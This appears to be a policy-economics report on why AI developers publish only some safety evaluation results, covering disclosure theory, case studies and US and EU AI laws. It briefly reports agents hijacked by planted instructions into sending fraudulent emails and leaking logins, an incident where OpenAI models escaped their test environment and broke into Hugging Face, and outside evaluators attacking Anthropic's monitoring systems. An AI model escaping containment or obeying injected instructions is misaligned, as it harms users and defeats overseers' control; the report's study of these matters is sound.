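Nutrition labels were voluntary in the United States until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required them on most food. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared the labels and supermarket sales of salad dressings before and after the law took effect. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the higher-fat ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, so a shopper could not tell a moderately fatty one from a very fatty one. Once labels became compulsory,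 sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

That fall does not prove that shoppers had been naive. Suppose the unlabelled dressings had health scores spread evenly between 0 and 40, and shoppers correctly estimated the average at 20. Compulsory labels would then lower their estimate for a dressing that scored 5 from 20 to 5, and raise it for one that scored 35 from 20 to 35. The worst products would lose sales even though nobody had overrated unlabelled dressings as a group. If shoppers had been naive, their average estimate across all the previously unlabelled dressings would have fallen. But the fall in sales does rule out full unraveling, because shoppers who already assumed the worst about every unlabelled dressing could not have thought less of one after reading its label.

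The evidence from films is stronger. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold it, which is called cold opening. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold-opened films earned 10 to 30 per cent more at the American box office than their quality and other characteristics would predict.

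The same economists report in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013) that studios withheld 163 of 1,414 films from critics before release between 2000 and 2009. When all the films were ranked by critics' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, the withheld ones averaged about 32 points lower than the others. Moviegoers therefore had good reason to be suspicious of withheld films, but many seem not to have been. People who saw a withheld film rated it about half a point lower out of ten than films of similar quality that critics had seen in advance, which suggests they had expected better. The extra revenue from withholding a film was also smaller in Mexico, where films often opened after American reviews had appeared.

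Brown and colleagues warn that withholding films from critics may not have caused the extra revenue. Studios choose which films to withhold, and a bad film with an excellent trailer might sell well anyway. The researchers doubt this explanation, because the advantage was smaller for films with unusually large marketing budgets. Withheld films earned about 6 per cent more on their opening weekend in 2000–2005, which could have been chance, and 35 per cent more in 2006–2009.

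Studios also withheld more of their films in the second period, about 18 per cent compared with 6 per cent in the first. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios noticed how well the withheld films did, while moviegoers learned more slowly because they choose only a few films a year. AI developers could have the same advantage, since each can see how all its customers respond to a missing result, while a customer sees only its own purchases.

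Moviegoers may also have failed to notice that reviews were missing. Brown and colleagues think many probably did not know which films studios had withheld from critics. Studios quote good reviews in their advertisements, but nothing draws attention to a missing review, or to a missing safety result.

Buyers can also reason partway towards the right answer. A moviegoer who doesn't consider why a film has no reviews expects it to be average, ranked at 50. Someone who thinks one step further realises that studios facing such moviegoers would avoid reviews for every film ranked below 50, and so expects an unreviewed film to be ranked at 25. Someone who thinks another step ahead assumes that the audience is a mixture of these two kinds of moviegoer. Brown and colleagues found that a model in which people reason a limited number of steps fitted the data better than one in which everybody reasons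 to the end, because the second model could not explain the extra revenue at all.

Buyers can also be wrong to assume the worst about a silent seller, as restaurant hygiene grades show. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examines Maricopa County in Arizona, which introduced voluntary grades from A to D in 2011. Only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a restaurant's grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, but among those with an A, the cleaner ones disclosed less often. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a restaurant that doesn't disclose its grade may be one of the cleanest in the city.

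Bederson and colleagues explain this partly by "countersignalling", in which a seller shows confidence by not boasting. A restaurant with a strong reputation can do without the card, while one with a weaker reputation needs it. *False Modesty* considers whether people might treat boasting about good news as bad news. Posting rates show that how suspicious diners should be of a restaurant without a grade depends on who else stays silent, but the rates alone cannot show whether diners were too trusting. Countersignalling looks like a poor explanation for AI developers' silence. It would lead the companies best known for safety to publish less than their middling rivals, but Anthropic publishes more than most.

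### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose between AI systems whose quality they know little about. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 15 per cent. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and found out after every decision whether the answer was right.

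The main experiment had six groups of 50 people. The groups differed in how many of the ten systems were poor (three, six or nine) and in whether participants saw an accuracy label as well as the systems' names. The label was only partly informative, because a third of the poor systems scored high on accuracy but had learned from poor data. A seventh group, of 30 people, had nine poor systems and also saw the quality of each system's data, so they could identify the one good system with certainty.

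Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would answer about 55 per cent of the questions correctly on their own. The table shows how often a delegated decision should be right and how often participants in the six main groups delegated.

| Poor systems out of ten | Right if chosen at random | Right if chosen from those with a high accuracy label | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
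| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

Participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. With three poor systems, most people would have done better delegating everything to AI, but they kept 40 per cent of decisions for themselves. With nine poor systems, even someone who read the labels carefully would usually have done better without AI. Participants overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time.

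The accuracy label helped people pick better systems but did not make them delegate more often. With the label, they got about 1.2 more answers in ten right when three systems were poor, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine poor systems, the gain was too small to rule out chance. People who saw everything got about three more answers in ten right than those who saw only names, but they delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions. They could always find a system that was right 90 per cent of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or remaining distrust of AI may explain why they didn't delegate more.

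Feedback almost eliminated naivety in the secret-number experiment, but it helped less here. It may have helped less because participants learned about the AI systems only when they used them. Someone who avoided AI because they expected most systems to be poor would rarely have discovered otherwise.

The experiment provides little evidence about how buyers interpret a developer's silence, because the researchers decided what to hide and hid the same information for every system in a group. Participants also lost their own bonuses when they chose badly. Erlei and colleagues note that people might behave differently if systems were poor because they were unsafe, and might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure.

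### DeepSeek's growth

Real users have had to decide whether to adopt models with few published safety results. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports tests of three DeepSeek models by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When researchers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

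CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and handed over users' login details.

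Yet NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one of the models, V3.1, received 97.5 million queries within four weeks of its release on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. That was about 25 per cent more than an American open-weight model received in its first month.

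These figures show that a lack of safety results did not prevent rapid growth, but they do not show why. Some users may have assumed that DeepSeek's models were about as safe as others. Some may have known about the weaknesses but cared more about having a capable model they could run themselves. Others may have added their own safeguards, or downloaded the models for research. Most of the growth also came before the government published its results, so the figures cannot show how users responded to those results. Buyers could also reasonably wonder whether politics had affected the choice of tests, since the announcement quoted the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

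The two weaknesses also affect different people. A hijacked agent could give away its owner's passwords, so a business that understood this risk would have a selfish reason to avoid the model. If someone uses a jailbreak to plan a crime, the victims may have no connection to the business. An informed buyer might therefore pay for protection against hijacking but not against jailbreaks.

DeepSeek's next generation shows how selective reporting can work even when buyers clearly care about the result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that on benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, selected in advance, it matched a model released about eight months earlier. V4 Pro also cost less to run than the closest American alternative on five of seven benchmarks. A customer choosing on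 capability and price can check both by trying the model.

### Buyers who understand the risk but do not pay for safety

A buyer may be indifferent to safety because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Suppose one model causes an expected $100 of harm per customer each year and another causes $20, but customers bear only 1 per cent of the harm. A fully informed customer who cared only about their own losses would pay at most 80 cents more for the safer model, although choosing it would save society $80. If the safer model cost a dollar more, that customer would choose the more dangerous one.

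Catastrophic harm is an extreme case. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, the model's customers could die too, but one customer's decision to use the model for office work would hardly change the chance of a pandemic. Customers who care about strangers might still pay more for a safer model, so customers' indifference is a matter of degree.

The effect on disclosure can be calculated. Let w be the weight that buyers give to the safety score when deciding what to pay. With a disclosure cost of c, the earlier threshold equation becomes

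wt − c = wt/2, so t = 2c/w.

If buyers give safety its full weight, developers facing a disclosure cost of 1 withhold only scores below 2. If buyers give it 10 per cent of that weight, developers withhold scores below 20. At 2 per cent or less, nobody publishes. If buyers give safety no weight, developers have no motive to start the unraveling, even if publishing is free.

Information alone cannot solve this problem. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff conclude in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory food labels usually work better at filling gaps in shoppers' knowledge than at reducing harm to others, such as environmental damage. Shoppers who learn that a food is bad for them have a direct reason to stop buying it, but those who learn that its production pollutes a distant river may not.

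Telling buyers the hidden result is one way to distinguish naive buyers from indifferent ones. Naive buyers who care about safety would pay less after learning that the model scored poorly, while indifferent buyers would pay the same. By this test, some people who bought the highest-fat salad dressings did care about fat. For AI, researchers could compare a model's use before and after an outside evaluation revealed a weakness, allowing for changes in price and competing models. They should study hijacking and help with biological weapons separately, because a buyer may care about one and not the other.

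### When a dangerous capability attracts buyers

Buyers may also disagree about whether a low safety score is bad. A security-testing firm, for example, might want a model that is good at hacking. NIST's 2026 evaluation used 285 difficult cybersecurity challenges to measure capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 71 per cent, which a more cautious buyer might see as a warning.

Suppose a share h of buyers want the dangerous capability and value a model at 100 minus its safety score, while the rest value it at the safety score itself. If a developer's price is the average of all these valuations, publishing a score of x earns it

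100h + (1 − 2h)x.

If a quarter of buyers want the capability, each extra point of safety raises the price by half a point. If publishing a score costs 5, developers then hide scores below 20, whereas they would hide only those below 10 if every buyer wanted safety. If 45 per cent of buyers want the capability, each extra point of safety raises the price by a tenth of a point, and no developer publishes at that cost.

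If more than half of buyers want the capability, the order reverses. The developers with the most dangerous models publish first, and those with the safest models stay silent. A cautious buyer who assumed that every silent developer was hiding a danger would then mistake the safest models for dangerous ones.

The average price may not matter if developers can choose their customers. A developer with a very capable hacking model could sell to security firms, and one with a very cautious model could sell to schools. Both would want to publish their results, and developers with middling scores would have the least to gain from publishing. Access restrictions complicate this, because a developer could advertise a dangerous skill to everyone but sell it only to customers it had vetted.

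### Different audiences for the same silence

Consumers choosing a chatbot for everyday questions have little reason to study a system card. They may also assume that some authority has tested every model on sale, as people often do with cars or medicines. If so, they won't see a missing safety result as the developer's decision, and they have no reason to ask what the developer is hiding.

**Businesses** have more at stake, because their own customers may blame them for an AI system's mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells an AI system to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the fine or the damage to its reputation. Competition leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit,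 since a safer system helps each one win business from its rivals. But the provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not give it the full benefit of a safer system. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model covers the kind of harm that business customers have the clearest reason to care about.

A large business can also ask a developer for results privately, under a confidentiality agreement. The developer could satisfy its most demanding customers this way and publish nothing, and outsiders would wrongly conclude that nobody had asked. Private answers also make it less likely that one attentive customer will persuade a developer to publish a result that everybody can read.

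Regular customers may notice when a result disappears from one system card to the next, which could discourage developers from ever publishing it. Jin and colleagues describe a 2011 theory by Grubb in which a seller withholds even good news because disclosing it now would make silence harder to explain later. A developer that expected its next model to do badly on a biology test might prefer never to start reporting the test.

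Governments have a broader reason to care, because an attack may harm citizens who never bought the model. They can also run their own tests instead of relying on inference. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models because the weights were public, but it would need a developer's cooperation to examine a private model this way. A government may also want dangerous capabilities for its own military or intelligence agencies, even while it worries about them as a regulator.

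**Investors** have a financial reason to care about harm to strangers if it leads to lawsuits, restrictions or lost sales. Dye and Verrecchia had investors in mind, and investors could punish silence even when customers do not. This is consistent with Sarah Sun's suggestion that OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to raise money. But investors can question a company privately before they invest, and they may welcome a high dangerous-capability score as evidence that its technology is ahead.

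Insurers that cover a developer's or customer's liability for harm to third parties have a financial reason to ask about that harm. They can also ask for a specific result, which makes a refusal easier to interpret than a gap in a system card. But their interest depends on what the policy covers. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million would lose the same amount in a $10 million accident as in a $10 billion disaster, so it would care how likely a serious accident was but not how far the damage exceeded the limit. If the policy excluded attacks with biological weapons, the insurer would have no direct financial reason to ask about them.

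## Would developers test less if they had to publish, and what do the new laws change?

So far q, the chance that a developer has run an evaluation, has been fixed. In practice each developer decides whether to test, based partly on what it would have to do with a bad result. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached the paradoxical conclusion that a seller will test its product and disclose what it learns unless the law requires disclosure.

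### One developer under two rules

Suppose an evaluation costs 10 to run. The developer does not know the score in advance, so it, like buyers, expects 50 on average.

If disclosure is voluntary and buyers believe that nobody tests, they pay 50 for a silent developer's model. A developer can take advantage of this by testing in secret. If the model scores above 50, the developer publishes the score and earns 75 on average. If it scores below 50, the developer says nothing and still earns 50. The developer's average income is 62.5, or 52.5 after paying for the test, which is more than the 50 it would earn without testing.

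Every other developer can work this out, and so can buyers. Once buyers assume that all developers test, they take silence to mean a hidden result, and unraveling drives a silent developer's price down to 0. A developer that tests now keeps 40 on average, while one that doesn't gets nothing, so buyers' suspicion has made testing practically compulsory.

Suppose the law requires developers to publish any result they have, and the state enforces this perfectly. Buyers then believe a developer that says it has not tested, and they pay it 50. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, which earns it 50 on average but leaves only 40 after the cost of testing, so no developer tests.

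| Rule and buyers' belief | Price of silence | Average income with a test, after its cost | Income without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, buyers think nobody tests | 50 | 52.5 | 50 |
| Voluntary, buyers think everybody tests | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Duty to publish existing results | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Developers as a group earn 50 with a duty to publish and 40 without one, so they might welcome a law that requires them to publish any test results they have but doesn't require them to test.

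Even under voluntary disclosure, "nobody tests" can persist if the test costs more than 12.5, because a secret test is then unprofitable when buyers expect none. But "everybody tests" can also persist at any cost up to 50, because buyers who expect testing would pay nothing to a developer that stays silent. For an expensive evaluation such as a human uplift trial, buyers' expectations could therefore determine whether all developers test or none do.

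### Is more testing always better?

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) extends the argument to firms with different testing costs. Some firms find testing too expensive, so buyers can't be sure that a silent firm is hiding something. Suppose developers' testing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If disclosure were voluntary, about 13 developers in 100 would test, and 7 of them would publish. If developers had to publish their results, none would test.

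That contrast is starker than in Polinsky and Shavell's own model, where a firm that knows its product's risk can also set a better price and so has some reason to test even when it must publish. It has more reason to test under voluntary disclosure, because it can hide bad results and would come under suspicion if it didn't test.

Either rule can be better for society. A duty to publish protects buyers from known dangers that firms would otherwise hide, and spares untested firms from undeserved suspicion. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so buyers learn of more good test results and buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that a legislator could use to determine which effect is larger.

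Their conclusion assumes that the harm falls on the product's buyers. If firms must compensate every buyer for any harm, buyers no longer need to know the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. But compensating buyers doesn't help other people harmed by a dangerous capability.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had earlier favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers. He distinguishes information that only reveals a product's value early from information that increases that value. Suppose the test that costs 10 also reveals faults that the developer can repair, raising its average score from 50 to 65. The developer then keeps 55 if it tests and publishes, compared with 50 if it doesn't test, so it tests even though it must publish the result. If the repairs added only 5, it would not test, and nothing would be lost because the test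 would cost more than it was worth. Under voluntary disclosure, the developer would pay for that test anyway in the hope of good news to publish, which is why Shavell considers the incentive to test excessive.

But the argument works only if buyers pay for all the benefits of the test. If the repair worth 5 to buyers also prevented harm worth 30 to other people, the developer would still skip a test costing 10, because buyers would pay only for their own benefit. For dangerous-capability evaluations, too little testing seems a more serious worry than too much. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* adds that even voluntary disclosure can lead to too little testing when the party that investigates has too little bargaining power to keep most of the gain.

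Developers also tend to know something about a model before they test it, because they have seen how earlier models performed and what went into the training data. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that when owners already have better information than buyers, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result, and voluntary disclosure can be better.

However, a duty to publish may not stop all testing if developers already know something about how safe their models are. Suppose half of developers privately expect a score of 70 and the other half expect 30. Under the duty, the first half test, publish and keep 60 on average after paying for the test. Buyers realise that the untested developers are the other half and pay them 30. Those developers would keep only 20 if they tested, so they don't. Half the industry still tests, but the untested models are the more dangerous half.

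### Choosing an easy test

A developer that does test can also choose which test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller that picks a test in private. Buyers learn which test it picked only if the seller publishes the result. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, so a seller with a bad score can pretend that its test produced none.

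Suppose each test produces a usable result 75 per cent of the time. Buyers expect developers to use a pass/fail test with a pass mark of 50, and developers publish only passes. Buyers then pay 35 when a developer stays silent. A developer could secretly switch to a test with a pass mark of 33.3. It would pass more often, but buyers would pay 66.7 for the easier pass instead of 75. The developer's average income would still rise from 50 to 50.8, so developers would not keep using the harder test. Once buyers expect the easier test, they pay 33.3 for silence, and no other test would earn a developer more.

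Sellers end up with the test that makes silence worth the least, which DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle. One benefit is that this favours accurate tests that rarely fail to give a result. But accuracy matters only around the point where a seller decides whether to publish. A test that separates scores of 30 from 40 is enough, even if it treats 40 and 95 alike. If simple tests are cheaper, sellers choose them and set the pass mark too low. Buyers would learn more if a regulator raised it. An outside certifier with a monopoly would also set a harder test, but its fees would deter some sellers from testing.

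A developer that says its model stays below a risk threshold it wrote itself is reporting a pass/fail result of this kind. Meta, for example, found that Muse Spark's remaining risk was "moderate or lower." Readers can't tell from that finding alone whether the model is very safe or barely qualified, though Meta also published fuller results.

The theory may be too optimistic about AI because it assumes that buyers can judge a test once they see it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers who make little effort to draw out an ability may not find it, and a reader of the system card may be unable to tell how hard they tried. Buyers would then give a careless test as much credit as a thorough one, and developers would lose the incentive to make their tests accurate.

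In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022), more detailed evidence costs more, and the seller pays for at most a yes-or-no answer, which it has certified only if the news is good. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), sellers who can prove at least some good news reveal everything they have learned, and influence buyers only by choosing what not to find out. A developer could similarly publish every result it has and still avoid a test it expects to fail.

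### Damages for hiding a result

Penalties for concealment can backfire, as Dye (2017) shows in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*. In his model, a seller is required to disclose what it knows. If an investigator later discovers a hidden estimate, the seller pays buyers damages in proportion to how much they overpaid. The seller discloses less often when damages or the chance of being caught go up.

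This happens because buyers expect the compensation and pay for it in advance. Suppose 75 per cent of developers have a result. Without damages, they hide scores below 33.3. Now suppose a court finds half of the hidden results and makes those developers refund the overpayment. Buyers are then partly insured, so they pay more for a model with no published result, and its price rises to 38.7. A developer with a score of 36, which would have published without damages, can now stay silent and expect to keep about 37.4 after any refund.

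Dye's 2015 draft shows that the result holds only if expected damages are smaller than the overpayment. Otherwise, sellers with bad news would rather disclose it. Fines paid to the state work differently because they don't insure buyers. If each developer with a hidden result in the example expected to pay a fine of 5 instead of a refund, the threshold would fall from 33.3 to about 28.5. California punishes violations of its law with civil penalties of this kind, so Dye's paradox does not apply to them directly. The paradox applies better to a business customer that could sue a developer over a result hidden before the sale.

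Economists have since questioned how general the paradox is. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Damages and Materiality*, summarise two replies. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) assume that hiding news also brings a fixed loss of reputation, which makes managers disclose very bad results but not moderately bad ones. Choi and Spier (2022) find that stronger liability deters firms with poor projects from raising money, and that society gains as damages rise. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski let news arrive over time and find that higher damages can persuade managers to switch from publishing only good news to publishing everything, especially if courts also set a suitable standard for which omissions matter.

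Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that the risk of being sued for hiding bad news also leads firms to disclose less good news. Stricter law may still be an efficient way to get more information to investors.

Dye points out that a seller can escape liability either by disclosing what it knows or by never finding out. Unless the law also requires testing, larger penalties for concealment therefore bring back the original problem by giving sellers a reason not to test.

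### What the rules require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the transparency reports must summarise the model's capabilities, risk assessment results, any third-party evaluations and the safeguards. Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models go to the state, not the public.

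SB 53 lets each developer decide how to assess catastrophic risk, rather than listing tests that all must run. The developer must write its approach into its framework and follow it. If a framework names a test, buyers have good reason to assume that the developer ran it, because skipping it would break the law. They can infer little from a vague framework. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes frameworks that leave outside testing to the developer's discretion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it where it is "available and feasible".

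Companies must publish assessments only if their annual revenue is above $500 million, and only for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Some of the developers that publish least may fall below one of these limits.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach, relying mainly on frameworks that developers write themselves and on incident reports to the state. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

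Under Illinois's SB 315, according to Charnock and colleagues, large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. An auditor could find that a company had not done what its framework promised. But the auditor checks compliance and does not test the model, so the audit cannot reveal a danger that nobody has tested for.

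The European Union goes furthest in requiring tests. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies can sign a Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code also requires qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signatories send the full report to the European AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

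| Rule | Does it require tests? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only those in the developer's own framework | The public sees summaries for new models; the state sees summaries for internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Mainly those in the developer's own framework | Mostly as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework plus a yearly compliance audit | The public sees the framework; some reports stay with the state |
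| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for four named risks | The AI Office sees the full report; the public sees a summary at most |

Mistral signed the European Code in 2025. If its largest model is powerful enough that the Code covers it, the company should have evaluated it for all four risks, and the AI Office should know the outcome. Buyers who understood this could no longer assume that Mistral was silent because it had never tested.

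Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the testing paradox to current law. If a company has to report only what comes up in a risk assessment, and no rule sets out what the assessment must contain, it gains by assessing less or not at all. They want minimum requirements for assessments, and would let companies submit some findings anonymously or in aggregate so that the companies that look hardest for problems are not punished.

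### Evidence from 2026

Some evidence suggests that California's law matters. Meta gave no figures for Llama 4 but reported results for Muse Spark after the law took effect. Meta's AI work had also come under new leadership, so the law may not be the reason. xAI published its card for Grok 4.1 before the law took effect, so the card's gaps are not evidence about compliance.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much the state laws leave to the developer's discretion. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena argue that none of the three state laws clearly required OpenAI to report this. All three laws use the same four categories of reportable incident.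 Three of the categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The exemption for tests is sensible, because without it a developer that tried to provoke deception would have to report any it found, while one that never looked would have nothing to report. But Arnold and Llerena think the other conditions go too far, because a government may need the report to find out whether the risk has increased. Even when a report is compulsory, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

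Whistleblowers can also bring information from inside a company to the state, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law extends protection to them. A developer that hides a result therefore runs more risk that an official will learn of it, though this won't affect what buyers pay unless they learn of it too.

### Would it help to make testing visible?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, lists testing before release among the areas where outsiders lack information. One remedy would be a public register where developers record each evaluation before running it, giving the evaluation's name, the version of the model, whether the safeguards will be on, and what would count as a dangerous result. If no result followed, buyers would know that one was missing.

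In Dye's 1985 theory, registering tests would restart the unraveling, because a developer with a registered test could no longer pretend it had not tested. But a voluntary register might also reduce testing. If buyers can see that a developer has not tested, they have no reason to suspect it of hiding a result, so they pay 50. A developer that tests in public also earns 50 on average, minus the cost of the test. DeMarzo and colleagues find, as do Whitmeyer and Zhang, that a seller would prefer not to test when testing is visible and costly. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that buyers are never better off when they can watch the seller gather evidence, and are sometimes worse off.

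Their conclusion assumes that a seller knows no more than its buyers. If developers already have some idea of their scores, buyers who see that a developer chose not to test become suspicious, as they did of the developers that expected 30. A register would work best where testing is cheap, useful to the developer or compulsory. Otherwise, it might mostly show that developers did not test.

Developers can also announce that outsiders have examined them. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the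 Hugging Face attack, but could not question the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more.

Charnock and colleagues list four options for disclosing a review's outcome: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. If a developer says only that a review took place, sceptical buyers would hold that against it, while naive ones might be reassured. A developer that waits for the findings before announcing a review can also keep quiet if they are bad.

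Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive material, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. That would make publishing hazardous findings less risky without letting the developer hide that they exist.

### What happened to antidepressant trials

In medicine, researchers have measured what a complete list of tests can reveal. Drug companies seeking US approval must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials before the results are known. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

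The FDA knew of 74 trials and judged 38 positive, of which journals had published 37. Of the other 36, which the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only 3 were published in line with the FDA's view. As a result, 94 per cent of the trials in journals appeared positive, compared with 51 per cent of all the trials by the FDA's judgement. On average, the published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full record did.

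Doctors mostly read journals, so what the regulator knew did little to help them. Customers in Europe could be in the same position if the AI Office receives full reports and they see only what companies choose to publish. The 11 trials with misleadingly positive accounts also show that a register needs to record more than the name of a test. Researchers could change which outcome they emphasised after seeing the data, and a developer could likewise report only the attempts or model versions that did well.

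Turner and colleagues measured selective publication, not the effect of a public register. They could not tell whether companies had withheld the trials with unfavorable results or journals had rejected them. An AI developer can publish without a journal's approval, so it cannot blame journals when its results go unpublished.

Registration is easier to enforce for medical trials than for AI evaluations, partly because a company cannot secretly give a drug to hundreds of patients to see whether a trial is worth registering. An AI developer can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon and register it only if the model does well. It could also test dozens of versions during training before choosing one to register. An auditor with access to the computing records might catch this, but a public list alone would not reveal it. The FDA can also insist on trials because a company may not sell a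 new drug without them, whereas the American state laws do not make the sale of a model depend on passing a particular evaluation.

### Matching the measures to the causes of silence

| Measure | Cause of silence it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish existing results | Disclosure costs and naive buyers, because a tested developer may not stay silent | Developers that avoid testing |
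| Required tests with published results | All three standard exceptions, for the tests named | Unlisted dangers and half-hearted testing |
| Required tests reported only to a regulator | Dye-style uncertainty, if buyers know about the requirement | Naive buyers and the cost of publishing |
| Advance registration | Dye-style uncertainty | The cost of publishing, naive buyers and, if voluntary, the choice not to test |
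| Statement that an outside assessment took place | Dye-style uncertainty about that assessment | Naive buyers, who may find it reassuring |
| Redacted public reports | Costs from hazardous details or trade secrets | Legal and political costs of the finding itself |

None of these measures makes buyers who don't care about safety pay more for a safer model, so a register or a statement about an outside review puts little pressure on developers who sell to them. A required test doesn't depend on pressure from customers, but someone still has to decide which tests to require and check that developers try hard enough to find the danger.

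## Which exception best explains partial safety disclosure?

Any of the three standard exceptions could lead developers to withhold the worst third of their safety results and publish the rest. On the 0 to 100 scale, the disclosure threshold is 33.3 if 75 per cent of developers ran the evaluation, if publishing costs 16.7 points, or if half of all buyers are naive.

The share of developers that publish isn't enough to identify the cause either. If half of the industry publishes nothing, q (the chance that a developer ran the evaluation) could be 75 per cent, the disclosure cost could be 25, or every buyer could be naive. Prices and hidden scores could help identify the cause, as the table shows for the case where developers withhold the worst third.

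| | Dye-style uncertainty (q = 75%) | Disclosure cost (c = 16.7) | Naive buyers (n = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent developers per 100 | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Price of silence | 33.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| True average of silent developers | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Price of the worst published score | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Effect of proof that a silent developer ran the test | It publishes | None | None |

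The market overpays for silent models as a group only when some buyers are naive. In this example, it overpays by 16.7 points. To use this test, a researcher would need to measure the models' safety after buyers had paid for them.

Only a disclosure cost makes the price jump at the disclosure threshold. A developer with a score of 33 stays silent and sells for 16.7, while one with a score of 34 discloses, sells for 34 and keeps 17.3 after the cost. They earn almost the same, but their prices differ by about 17. With the other two exceptions, the lowest-scoring model with published results sells for the same price as a model whose developer stays silent.

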